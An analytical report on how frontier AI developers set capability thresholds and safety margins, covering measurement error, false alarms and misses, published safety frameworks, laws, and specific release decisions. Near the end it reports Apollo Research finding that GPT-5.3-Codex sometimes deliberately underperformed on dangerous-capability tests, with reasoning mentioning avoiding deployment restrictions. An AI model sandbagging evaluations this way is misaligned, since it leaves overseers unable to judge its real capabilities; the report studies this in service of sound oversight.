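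How closely tests cover each level is the detection rate, r. If the threshold is y* and the system's true level is y, the chance that no test has yet revealed the crossing is

chance of a miss = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

At the threshold, the integral is zero and a miss is certain. Under the ordinary measurement model, in which a score can be too high or too low, the chance of a miss there is 50%. Detection becomes likely only as the system moves past the threshold into levels that other tests cover.

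Bova and colleagues use a danger scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5, and compare two sets of tests, one with four times the detection rate of the other. The weaker set has a little under a 10% chance of failing to detect the crossing by the time danger reaches 10. When it does detect the crossing, it is on average 1.5 units late, compared with 0.5 for the stronger set.

They then suppose that the developer has few tests for levels above 6, perhaps because harder tests take longer to write. The chance of missing the crossing altogether rises to 40% for the weaker set and from almost nothing to about 10% for the stronger set. If the threshold is in the poorly tested range, the chance of a miss is over 80% for both. A developer with many easy questions and only a few hard ones is close to this situation, as METR was when Claude Mythos Preview became too capable for METR's software tasks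 to measure.

A developer could add a guard band by putting the trigger at 4 instead of 5. A detection rate of 0.5 per unit reproduces the paper's results for the weaker set. At that rate, the formula gives a 39% chance that the alarm will have gone off by the time the system reaches 5. For the stronger set, the chance is 86%. In this model, a guard band is useful only if the developer has good tests for the levels inside it.

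If all the tests are above the threshold, the developer learns little about how fast danger is rising until the system has almost reached the threshold, and may be unprepared when it does. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

Their numbers are illustrative. They looked at real evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and found it difficult to work out a detection rate from either. Because their model includes no false alarms, lowering the trigger always looks beneficial, so the model can't be used to work out how wide a guard band should be.

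### The case against wide guard bands

If most alarms are false, people stop taking them seriously. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, a trigger at 65.1% produces about 192 alarms, of which 88% are false, almost the same share that led HHS to raise its opiate cut-off. But even with the trigger at 67.8%, the best setting for those costs, 78% of alarms are false. When dangerous models are rare and misses are very harmful, most alarms will be false even if the developer has chosen the best trigger, so a high share of false alarms doesn't by itself show that a guard band is too wide. A developer can keep alarms credible by following each one with a more specific test, as HHS did, and reserving the most burdensome response for models that fail both.

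The cost rule may also exaggerate the danger of models just above the threshold. It counts the full cost of a miss for any model above the threshold, yet a model at 71% can hardly be much more useful to an attacker than one at 69%. If the cost of each error instead grows in proportion to the distance from the threshold, the ideal guard band for a ratio of 19 to 1 shrinks from 1.645 to 1.14 standard errors, which puts the trigger at 66.6%. This argument is good where harm rises gradually, but weaker if at some point a novice can suddenly finish a task that nobody could finish before.

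A third objection is that if one careful developer delays its model, customers may move to a less careful rival, and the public may be no safer. The delay still helps if the careful developer's model is the most capable, because nobody else can yet offer attackers the same ability. If several developers have equally capable models, the objection is a reason for them all to adopt the same guard band, since none would then lose customers by using it.

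Making the test more precise is a better way to avoid the costs of a wide guard band. In the example with 1,000 models, halving the standard error to 1.5 points raises the best trigger to 68.3%. False alarms fall from 69 to 33 and misses from 2.7 to 0.8, so the total cost drops from 120 to 49. Using four times as many independent questions would halve the standard error, provided the remaining error is random.

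## Where do developers' safety frameworks put their triggers?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety frameworks, but none states how often it is willing to miss a dangerous model. Their frameworks define capability thresholds in words and mostly leave staff to judge, after testing, whether a model has reached one. Anthropic once put a number on its guard band, but measured it in computing power rather than points on a test.

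### Anthropic's six-times buffer

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute" between the models it cleared and the capability threshold. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. If a developer uses three times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold.

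The buffer had to cover the progress models would make before the next round of tests, which was due each time effective compute grew fourfold. That left a factor of only 1.5 for everything else, including measurement error.

Whether 1.5 was enough depends on how fast scores rise with effective compute. Suppose the threshold corresponds to 60% on a test, and each doubling of effective compute adds 5 points. A sixfold buffer then equals about 13 points, which puts the trigger at 47%. A model with a true score of 50% will reach 60% just as the next test is due, so the current test has to catch it. A test with 100 independent questions would miss it more than one time in four. With 1,000 questions, the miss rate would be about 3%.

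A developer can do this calculation only if it can predict how scores will rise. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It used rough predictions and past observations instead. The company thought this posed minimal risk while capabilities were improving smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

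The same review found that some tests omitted basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk of a large underestimate to be low. But in the example above, an underestimate of only 3 points would use up the part of the buffer left for errors.

### "Sufficiently far" from the threshold

Version 2 of the policy, published the same month, dropped the number. Anthropic now had to make an affirmative case that its models were "sufficiently far" from the capability thresholds. Testers had to put as much work into elicitation as a likely attacker would, and to estimate informally how further training would change the results. According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic still aspired to set a precise buffer, but the science of evaluations was not mature enough to support one.

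The new wording put the burden of proof on the developer, much as radiation laboratories often presume that a sample is over the limit until the data show otherwise. In the earlier example of a 100-question test with the threshold at 60%, a score must be below about 52% to show with 95% confidence that a model is under the threshold, and above about 68% to show with the same confidence that it is over. A score of 55% shows neither, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. With 1,000 questions, the undecided range shrinks to between 57.5% and 62.5%.

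By early 2026 Anthropic's models were in an undecided range of this kind, the "zone of ambiguity" that the company gave as one reason for rewriting its policy. For example, its tests for whether a model could automate AI research had come to depend on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Under a strict reading, version 2 of the policy would have treated such a model as dangerous, since nobody could show that it was "sufficiently far" from the threshold. But the policy put no number on "sufficiently far", so a reader could not tell how much doubt it allowed.

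### What replaced it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect in February 2026. Anthropic has revised it four times since, and three of those revisions changed or clarified the definition of a capability threshold. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2.

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For each capability threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. It does not promise to meet this standard on its own at every threshold. Its stated reason is that if one careful company stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

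Anthropic also says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report discussing whether it believes its models have crossed one. The trigger is therefore the company's own conclusion from all the evidence, and the policy includes no margin for measurement error.

The lack of a margin matters less for the threshold on known chemical and biological weapons, because Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections there, which it calls ASL-3. The company no longer has to decide whether to build them each time a test gives a noisy result. The protections include automated filters on dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways round the filters, and security against theft of the model. A miss would be more serious at the higher threshold, for novel weapons. A model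 reaches that threshold if it could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, which no test can measure directly.

Another threshold applies as soon as it is "plausible" that a model could sabotage work inside an AI company or a government in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. This trigger comes early because a developer does not have to show that sabotage is probable. The argument for safety can therefore be fairly simple at first and rest mostly on what the model cannot do. The policy also suggests that developers might add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter safeguards, before the one for automated research, similar to the two triggers for drinking water.

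Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives an idea of what a "strong argument" looks like. Its case on sabotage by misaligned models has eight main claims, several with a likelihood in words. For instance, models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities, and severe misalignment that has escaped notice everywhere is "very unlikely". Readers may interpret these words differently. A reader who takes "unlikely" to mean a 20% chance should want safeguards if a miss is more than 4 times as bad as a false alarm, while one who takes it to mean 5% should want them only if a miss is more than 19 times as bad.

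### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

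In biology, a model counts as High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. But the control group in an uplift trial run today has today's internet, including any useful material AI has added since 2021. If this makes the control group more successful, the trial will understate uplift relative to the 2021 baseline, and the developer will be more likely to miss a High model.

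OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's leaders. If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, the group may clear the model. It can also conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. The group weighs all the evidence, including how far it trusts the tests. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its recommendation. The framework does not specify the indicative thresholds or how far below the dangerous level they should be.

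OpenAI's framework does set out how to treat some of the errors. It regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may find better methods later. If a model seems to be underperforming on purpose, testers must overcome this or use "a conservative upper bound" on its results. Comparing an upper bound with the threshold works like a guard band, because adding 1.645 standard errors to a score is equivalent to subtracting them from the trigger. However, the framework gives no confidence level for the bound, so the width of the band is unknown.

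OpenAI also aims for tests with "high precision and high recall". Recall is the share of dangerous models that the test flags, and precision is the share of flagged models that are dangerous. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, the best trigger when a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm had a recall of 88% and a precision of only 22%. Halving the test's standard error raised recall to 96% and precision to 40%. So a developer that insisted on high precision without reducing the test's error would have to raise its trigger and miss more dangerous models.

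If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI starts work on the safeguards before any formal finding. In December 2025 it was already planning as though each new model might be High, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*. On August 7, 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. About three and a half weeks later, it concluded that the model had reached that level. "Cannot rule out" is a much lower trigger than "has reached", and using it gave the company some time to prepare.

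OpenAI needed the time because its 2025 framework had not specified any safeguards for Critical models. The framework called for halting further development until OpenAI had set standards for them, and the company expected to update the text before any model got that far. An early warning is much less useful if the developer hasn't decided how to respond, and OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on August 18, after the Astra warning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

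OpenAI has since tied more of its checks to stages of development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes different safeguards for each stage. The company contains models in sandboxes (closed-off computer environments) during research, tests their alignment and watches them closely when staff begin to use them, and adds protection against misuse at release. A check required at every change of stage happens whatever the model scored, so noise in the scores cannot prevent it, although the people doing the check can still reach the wrong conclusion.

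### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing to prevent it. The framework also sets lower triggers, which later versions call alert thresholds. A model that reaches an alert threshold in "early warning evaluations" may be close enough to a critical level to reach it before the next round of tests. The company then examines the model more closely and plans its response.

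An alert threshold set below the critical level comes closest to the guard band that measurement theory recommends. If the critical level corresponds to 60% on a 100-question test and the alert threshold is 45%, a model that has reached the critical level will fail to set off the alert only about once in 1,000 tests. However, weaker models will also set off many alerts. A model with a true score of 50% would do so 84% of the time.

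The protection also depends on what happens after the alert. If the closer examination clears every model that has not been proved dangerous, it may wrongly clear half of the models that are exactly at the critical level, even though the alert caught almost all of them. A guard band at the alert is therefore useful only if the closer examination is also cautious and clears a model only on evidence that it is below the critical level. Google DeepMind's framework states the purpose of the margin but not its size, and it gives no error rate for either stage.

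### Two developers that published numbers

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, published a policy in 2024 with a cut-off of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public programming test. If one of its models scored higher at the end of training, Magic would have to adopt a full set of dangerous-capability tests before developing the model much further or releasing it. Anyone can check such a trigger, and it costs little to apply. But a programming score is only indirect evidence about biological or other dangerous abilities, which might improve much faster or slower than programming ability in a new model.

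In August 2025, xAI set a rule that a model could be released only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. This limit measures the model's safeguards rather than its capabilities, but the same statistics apply. On a 100-question test, a model whose true answer rate is 5% would pass 44% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%, the model could answer at most one of the 100 questions. A published limit therefore provides a safety margin only if the developer also states how many questions it will ask and what confidence level it requires.

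| Framework | What testers measure | What sets off safeguards | Who has to prove what | Margin or error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Preset tests of dangerous abilities | Passing the tests | Tests decide | Buffer of six times effective compute; no error rate |
| Anthropic, version 2 (2024) | Changing set of tests, plus forecasts | No convincing case that the model is far from the threshold | Company must show the model is far away | "Sufficiently far"; no number |
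| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | All the evidence in a Risk Report | Company's conclusion that a model has crossed | Company should make a "strong argument" that harm is contained | None stated |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Automated tests, then deep dives | Judgement by advisory group and leadership | Open, though work on safeguards starts once crossing looks likely | Scores count as a lower bound; no number |
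| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Early warning evaluations | Alert threshold, then closer examination | Alert starts a review; standard for the review not stated | Margin intended; size not stated |
| Magic, 2024 | Score on a programming test | More than 50% | Score decides | None beyond the early cut-off |
| xAI, 2025 | Share of restricted questions answered | 1 in 20 or more | Score decides | None stated |

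*Safeguards at Magic means the duty to adopt full dangerous-capability tests. At xAI it means withholding release.*

### What does the law require?

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is the only main legal text that requires a safety margin. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, based at least partly on model capabilities, and decide in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable. That judgment must include a safety margin appropriate to the risk.

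The code lists three sources of uncertainty for the margin to cover: capabilities may improve after the assessment, the assessment may be wrong (for example, because of weak elicitation), and people may get round the safeguards. The first two correspond closely to parts of the trigger formula. If the threshold is 60% on a 100-question test, and a developer allows 5 points for progress before the next test, 5 for weak elicitation and 8 for random error, the trigger falls to 42%. The code doesn't give a method for calculating these allowances or a minimum size for the margin. A developer could meet the wording with a much smaller margin if it could persuade the regulator that this was appropriate.

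California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk, but it lets them choose the thresholds and does not mention a safety margin. They must follow what they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and explain any material changes. This may discourage precise commitments, because a prosecutor could more easily show that a company had ignored a 5% miss rate than that a model was not "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

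New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers dropped that ban from the final version.

GovAI describes the companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. But the best-known frameworks may not be the ones that now bind the companies. Anthropic deals with SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents. OpenAI likewise covers its duties under the Californian and European laws in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which exists alongside the older Preparedness Framework. Anyone checking whether a developer has broken a legal promise about its triggers has to read the compliance document.

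Developers have begun to ask for more legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes five principles for legislation and calls for required risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic also plans to publish its own policy on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

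Slower progress would make triggers easier to set. If progress were half as fast, a developer that tests every six months could allow for gains between tests by setting its trigger a factor of about 1.8 below the threshold, instead of 3.2. It would still need the same allowance for measurement error.

### Judgement or fixed numbers?

Developers argue for judgement partly on practical grounds. Anthropic's most accurate tests changed so often that it was awkward to have the board approve a fixed set in advance. Anthropic also argued, rightly, that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too strict for the danger they were supposed to indicate. Judgement can also help with weak elicitation, since an experienced tester may notice that a model scored badly because it had poor tools.

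Judgement has a miss rate too, but nobody can work it out from the policy. Relying on judgement also gives a company that wants to release a model more room to explain away an awkward result. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle and complains that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay from inside the company, replies that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a fair point about what the old policy promised, and it suggests the old numbers were never as firm as they looked, but it doesn't make the new policy easier to check.

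OpenAI has faced similar criticism. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2025 text, approves of the framework's structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the review objects that the sections on safeguards do not specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

An outside assessment, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), found the same gap across the industry. It scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Hardly any developer had set a quantitative limit on the risk it would tolerate or named the capability at which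 it would pause development. Without a limit on risk, a developer has no agreed figure from which to derive an acceptable miss rate.

The grades predate Anthropic's version 3 and OpenAI's 2026 changes, and they compare a young industry with old ones. OpenAI treats safety cases as a goal because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. That is a good reason not to claim a precise probability of catastrophe, but a weaker one for leaving out a test's standard error, which a developer can calculate in a few minutes.

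Anthropic relies on staff and outside reviewers to check its judgements. It shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. Outside reviewers must examine a report if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information. They then publish any disagreements with the company. But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, so if it misses the crossing, this requirement does not apply. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can still ask for a review, and since April 2026 it has not had to wait for a model to cross any threshold.

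## What did developers do when biological or cyber capability could not be ruled out?

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 together in May 2025, it applied its baseline safeguards, ASL-2, to Sonnet 4 and the stricter ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4, the more capable model. Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 could significantly help a novice make a biological weapon, but it could no longer rule this out. Under its policy at the time, that doubt was sufficient reason to apply the stricter safeguards.

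### Could the Opus 4 trial tell safe from dangerous?

Much of the doubt came from an uplift trial. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic had estimated that the risk would stay acceptable if a model multiplied scores by no more than 2.8, and that a factor of 5 would add significant risk.

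| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

All the participants, with or without Claude, made critical errors in their plans.

Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, so a developer that compared only these two numbers would have cleared the model. Anthropic judged the result too close to do that, and the size of the error bars supports its judgement. Anthropic doesn't say whether the ± figures are standard errors or 95% intervals, so the next table covers both.

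| If the true uplift were | Chance of a result as low as Opus 4's | Chance of a result as low as Sonnet 4's |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8× | 36% to 43% | 8% to 23% |
| 5× | 3% to 17% | 1% to 10% |

*Calculated from Anthropic's figures with the normal approximation. The lower number in each pair treats ± as a 95% interval, the higher one as a standard error.*

A model whose true effect was to multiply scores by 2.8 would have measured at or below Opus 4's 2.53 more than a third of the time. To rule out 2.8 with 95% confidence after that result, Anthropic would have needed about 190 people per group, even if its error bars were 95% intervals.

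No model could have reached the upper level, an uplift of 5. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have had an uplift of only 4. Anthropic's alternative version of that level, a rise of 80 points, would have required an average score of 105%. A developer that waited for either result before adding safeguards would have missed every dangerous model.

The trial alone wasn't enough to clear Sonnet 4 either, since a model at 2.8 could have produced Sonnet 4's result more than 5% of the time. Participants had also used an early snapshot that was probably weaker than the released model. Anthropic therefore relied on other evidence. Deloitte's experts found Sonnet 4 about as helpful as its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and clearly less helpful than Opus 4.

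Anthropic also tested both models on two long virology tasks. A score below 50% would rule out the dangerous capability, a score above 80% would rule it in, and a score in between would mean more evidence was needed. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%. Anthropic pointed out that Sonnet 4's scores were below the rule-in level, but they were also above the rule-out level, which is the threshold that matters for clearing a model.

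The cut-off was for a model to match or beat experts on 27 of 33 questions about biological weapons. Both models beat the experts on 17. Luck is unlikely to explain so large a gap, although Anthropic warned that human grading made the scores unreliable. But a model exactly as good as the experts would beat them on about half the questions, as both models did. If the concern is that a novice could get expert knowledge from a model, the safety margin should put the cut-off below expert level, and this one was far above it.

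Anthropic said it had anticipated this when it released Sonnet 3.7 and had prepared the protections then. It could remove them if it later ruled the threshold out. Anthropic was thus risking a false alarm on Opus 4 and a miss on Sonnet 4. Its preparation had made the consequences of a false alarm fairly minor, limiting them to a moderate amount of extra computing and an occasional blocked question from a legitimate user.

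The trial was weak, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven developers that July, credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial.

### OpenAI's precautionary classifications

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out long tasks. OpenAI treated it as High in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Earlier models had been "on the cusp" of High, and OpenAI reasoned that several improvements that each looked minor could together take a model past the threshold. A developer that compares each model only with the previous one can therefore miss the crossing.

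The evidence on ChatGPT agent's biological capability was mixed. It beat the average human expert on 350 virology questions, but so did the much older GPT-4o, and the agent did no better than its predecessors. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it got the best score of any model so far, but that was still below the median expert's 42%. Seven outside experts rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10, but they also found errors that could delay a semi-experienced person by months.

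The agent's clearest improvement was on ten very hard biology questions from SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk. The agent answered four correctly, whereas OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. A model no better than o3 would get four or more right about one time in 20. However, SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually failed, so a different model of equal ability would tend to do better on them than o3.

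A score of 42% on 108 questions has a standard error of 4.8 percentage points. OpenAI's published intervals cover only the variation between repeated attempts at the same questions, and the company warned that they could be too narrow. OpenAI had earlier put o3 at 43% on the protocol questions, just above the median expert, but the score fell below the expert's after OpenAI did more to stop the model from finding the answers online.

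OpenAI's staff judged a mixed set of results rather than applying a cut-off, and chose to risk a false alarm. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that it had activated the safeguards without definitive evidence. OpenAI made the same choice for GPT-5 the following month.

The first such case in cybersecurity came in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests with preset cut-offs, called "canary thresholds". OpenAI considers that a model with High capability must pass all three, but that passing them doesn't prove High capability, because the tests are easier than attacking a well-defended target. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI could not be certain that it had High capability, but treated it as if it did.

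The new model only matched GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had judged to be below High, on a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. It scored 90% on a test of flaws in web applications, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI ran 34 challenges, so the difference is about one challenge. The company uses this test to measure consistency, which it had found lacking in GPT-5.2-Codex. If this was the test the older model failed, the cut-off was between 87% and 90%, and chance in the result of a single challenge could have changed the classification.

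The larger gap was on simulated computer networks, where GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.3-Codex's completion rate is 52% to 96%. The new model completed five scenarios that the old one failed, and failed one that the old one completed. If the two were equally capable, a split at least that favourable to the new model would occur about one time in nine. However, OpenAI had meanwhile repaired a loophole in the scenario that only the old model completed. Excluding that scenario lowers the chance to one in 32.

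Requiring a model to pass every test also raises the miss rate. If a model with High capability has an independent 90% chance of passing each of three tests, it will pass all three only 73% of the time. OpenAI's rule was cautious because it didn't require proof, but a model that narrowly failed one test might not have been classified as High.

Outside testing did not make the answer clearer. The security company Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better than GPT-5.2-Codex at attacking simulated networks (86% versus 68%), slightly worse at finding and exploiting flaws, and about equal at avoiding detection. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not classified as High, matched or beat the new model in all three categories. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in Irregular's harder suite of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used more definite wording than the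 system card, writing that this was the first model that "hits 'high'" in cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI followed the same sequence with Astra, one level higher. It based its August 2026 warning on a few days of tests and expert assessments. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and continued testing.

Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did much better on it than the previous model. Experts then tested Astra on a browser and an operating system with strong defences, where it found unreported flaws and combined them into working attacks. Sampling error matters much less here than on a multiple-choice test, because a model can guess an answer but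 is very unlikely to break into a well-defended browser by luck. But OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, so the company still had to judge how far it could generalize from two examples.

OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical and released it on September 3 with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and it expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first.

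### An alert at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows a two-stage trigger in use. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the company's cybersecurity test, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved two of the 11 through unintended shortcuts, but experts thought it could probably have solved them properly, and Google DeepMind counted them to be cautious. The score was above the alert threshold, so the company assessed the model more closely.

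For the closer look, Google DeepMind used 13 newer challenges that simulate complete attacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish, and the company concluded that the model was below the critical level. A result of 0 out of 13 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 21%, at 95% confidence. How reassuring that is depends on how many such attacks a dangerous model would complete, and results from the newer set were still preliminary. Google DeepMind accepted some risk of missing a dangerous capability, and kept safeguards in place to limit the harm if it did. A later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

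Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model set off the company's alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. At first, the company could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level. After further analysis, it decided that the model had not.

Gemini 3 Pro, assessed later, did not set off the alert. It did at least as well as Deep Think on the published multiple-choice biology tests, and notably better on one of them. But Google DeepMind had revised its framework between the two assessments. The framework now defines the critical level by the extra harm a model would be expected to cause, which the company says is closer to real-world risk. Google DeepMind (2025) described the new definitions as sharper. If the old level was stricter than the danger justified, raising it was reasonable. Because the level changed, though, the missing alert is not evidence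 that Gemini 3 Pro knows less than Deep Think.

### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the threshold for novel weapons

In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could help with known weapons, a capability it now calls CB-1. It had earlier described such help as a possibility it could not rule out. Anthropic also concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, the higher threshold for novel weapons.

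Three months earlier, Anthropic had said the same judgement was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic would have found it hard to meet a strict rule-out standard on that evidence.

An outside review by MCNAIR found that the Mythos 5.1 decision depended mostly on tests in which experts and non-experts worked with the model. Participants reported that it lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and reliable confidence in its advice. These qualities are worth assessing, and automated tests would probably miss them. But a developer can't repeat such sessions hundreds of times to get a narrow confidence interval, and other experts might have got better results from the model.

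Anthropic limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to users it had vetted. For the public version, Claude Fable 5.1, it kept the biological safeguards of the previous release, Fable 5. Anthropic had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and narrowed the block later. Filters in 2025 were meant to stop only a narrow class of requests, but those on Fable 5 initially turned away nearly every biologist, which shows how many legitimate users a false alarm can block.

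| Model | Main evidence | Cut-off | Decision | Error risked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Uplift of 2.53× with 8–10 people per group | 2.8× | Stricter safeguards | False alarm |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Uplift of 1.70× in the same trial | 2.8× | Baseline safeguards | Miss |
| ChatGPT agent | Mixed scores on biology tests, expert ratings | None decisive | Treated as High | False alarm |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 90% of 34 challenges, 12 of 15 scenarios | Pass on all three tests | Treated as High | False alarm |
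| Gemini 3 Pro (cyber) | 11 of 12 challenges, then 0 of 13 harder ones | Alert threshold, then expert judgement | Below critical level, safeguards kept | Miss |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (novel weapons) | Sessions with experts and non-experts | Judgement | Below CB-2, safeguards kept | Miss |

The companies were most willing to risk a false alarm when their safeguards were ready. Anthropic had prepared ASL-3 before it tested Opus 4, and OpenAI had spent months on its cyber protections before GPT-5.3-Codex. This fits the cost rule, since preparation makes a false alarm less disruptive. A company's caution at one threshold therefore doesn't reliably predict what it will do at the next, where its safeguards may be unfinished and a false alarm would stop a release. Astra is some evidence that a company will accept a delay even then.

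### Do the published results show why a model is safe?

Critics of these reports complain that companies publish scores without explaining why the scores mean a model is safe, or what result would have changed the decision. For example, Anthropic's cut-off on a virology test was the average expert score of 22.1%. Sonnet 4 scored above it and Anthropic still cleared the model, noting that the test was saturated because even the previous model had exceeded the cut-off. That is a fair reason to ignore the test, but once a developer has set aside the tests on which a model exceeded the cut-off, readers need to know which of the remaining tests the decision depended on.

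The research institute Epoch AI found that models had quickly overtaken human experts on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk. Either the models had become dangerous or the tests measured something easier than making a weapon. Companies generally assume the tests were easier, and laboratory trials with novices partly support that assumption. If companies clear a model for this reason, they should say how high a score would worry them.

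The other main complaint is that companies underestimate their models through weak elicitation. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for one version of Claude and 0.24 for its successor, but METR had already got 0.51 from the older version. The gap between the two testers was ten times the gap between the two models. Anthropic has said its scores are not directly comparable with METR's. Google DeepMind once raised a score on similar tasks from about 0.15 to 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts, as a real user would have.

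Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry, which may have made dangerous capabilities harder to rule out. In some cases, its written reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

The companies have partial answers. OpenAI calls its scores lower bounds and counts refusals in its biology tests as correct answers when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. It has also begun to explain some cut-offs. For instance, the level that suggests danger on one set of laboratory problems is 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Anthropic withholds some biological cut-offs and results because they are sensitive, but shares its full assessment with outside testers.

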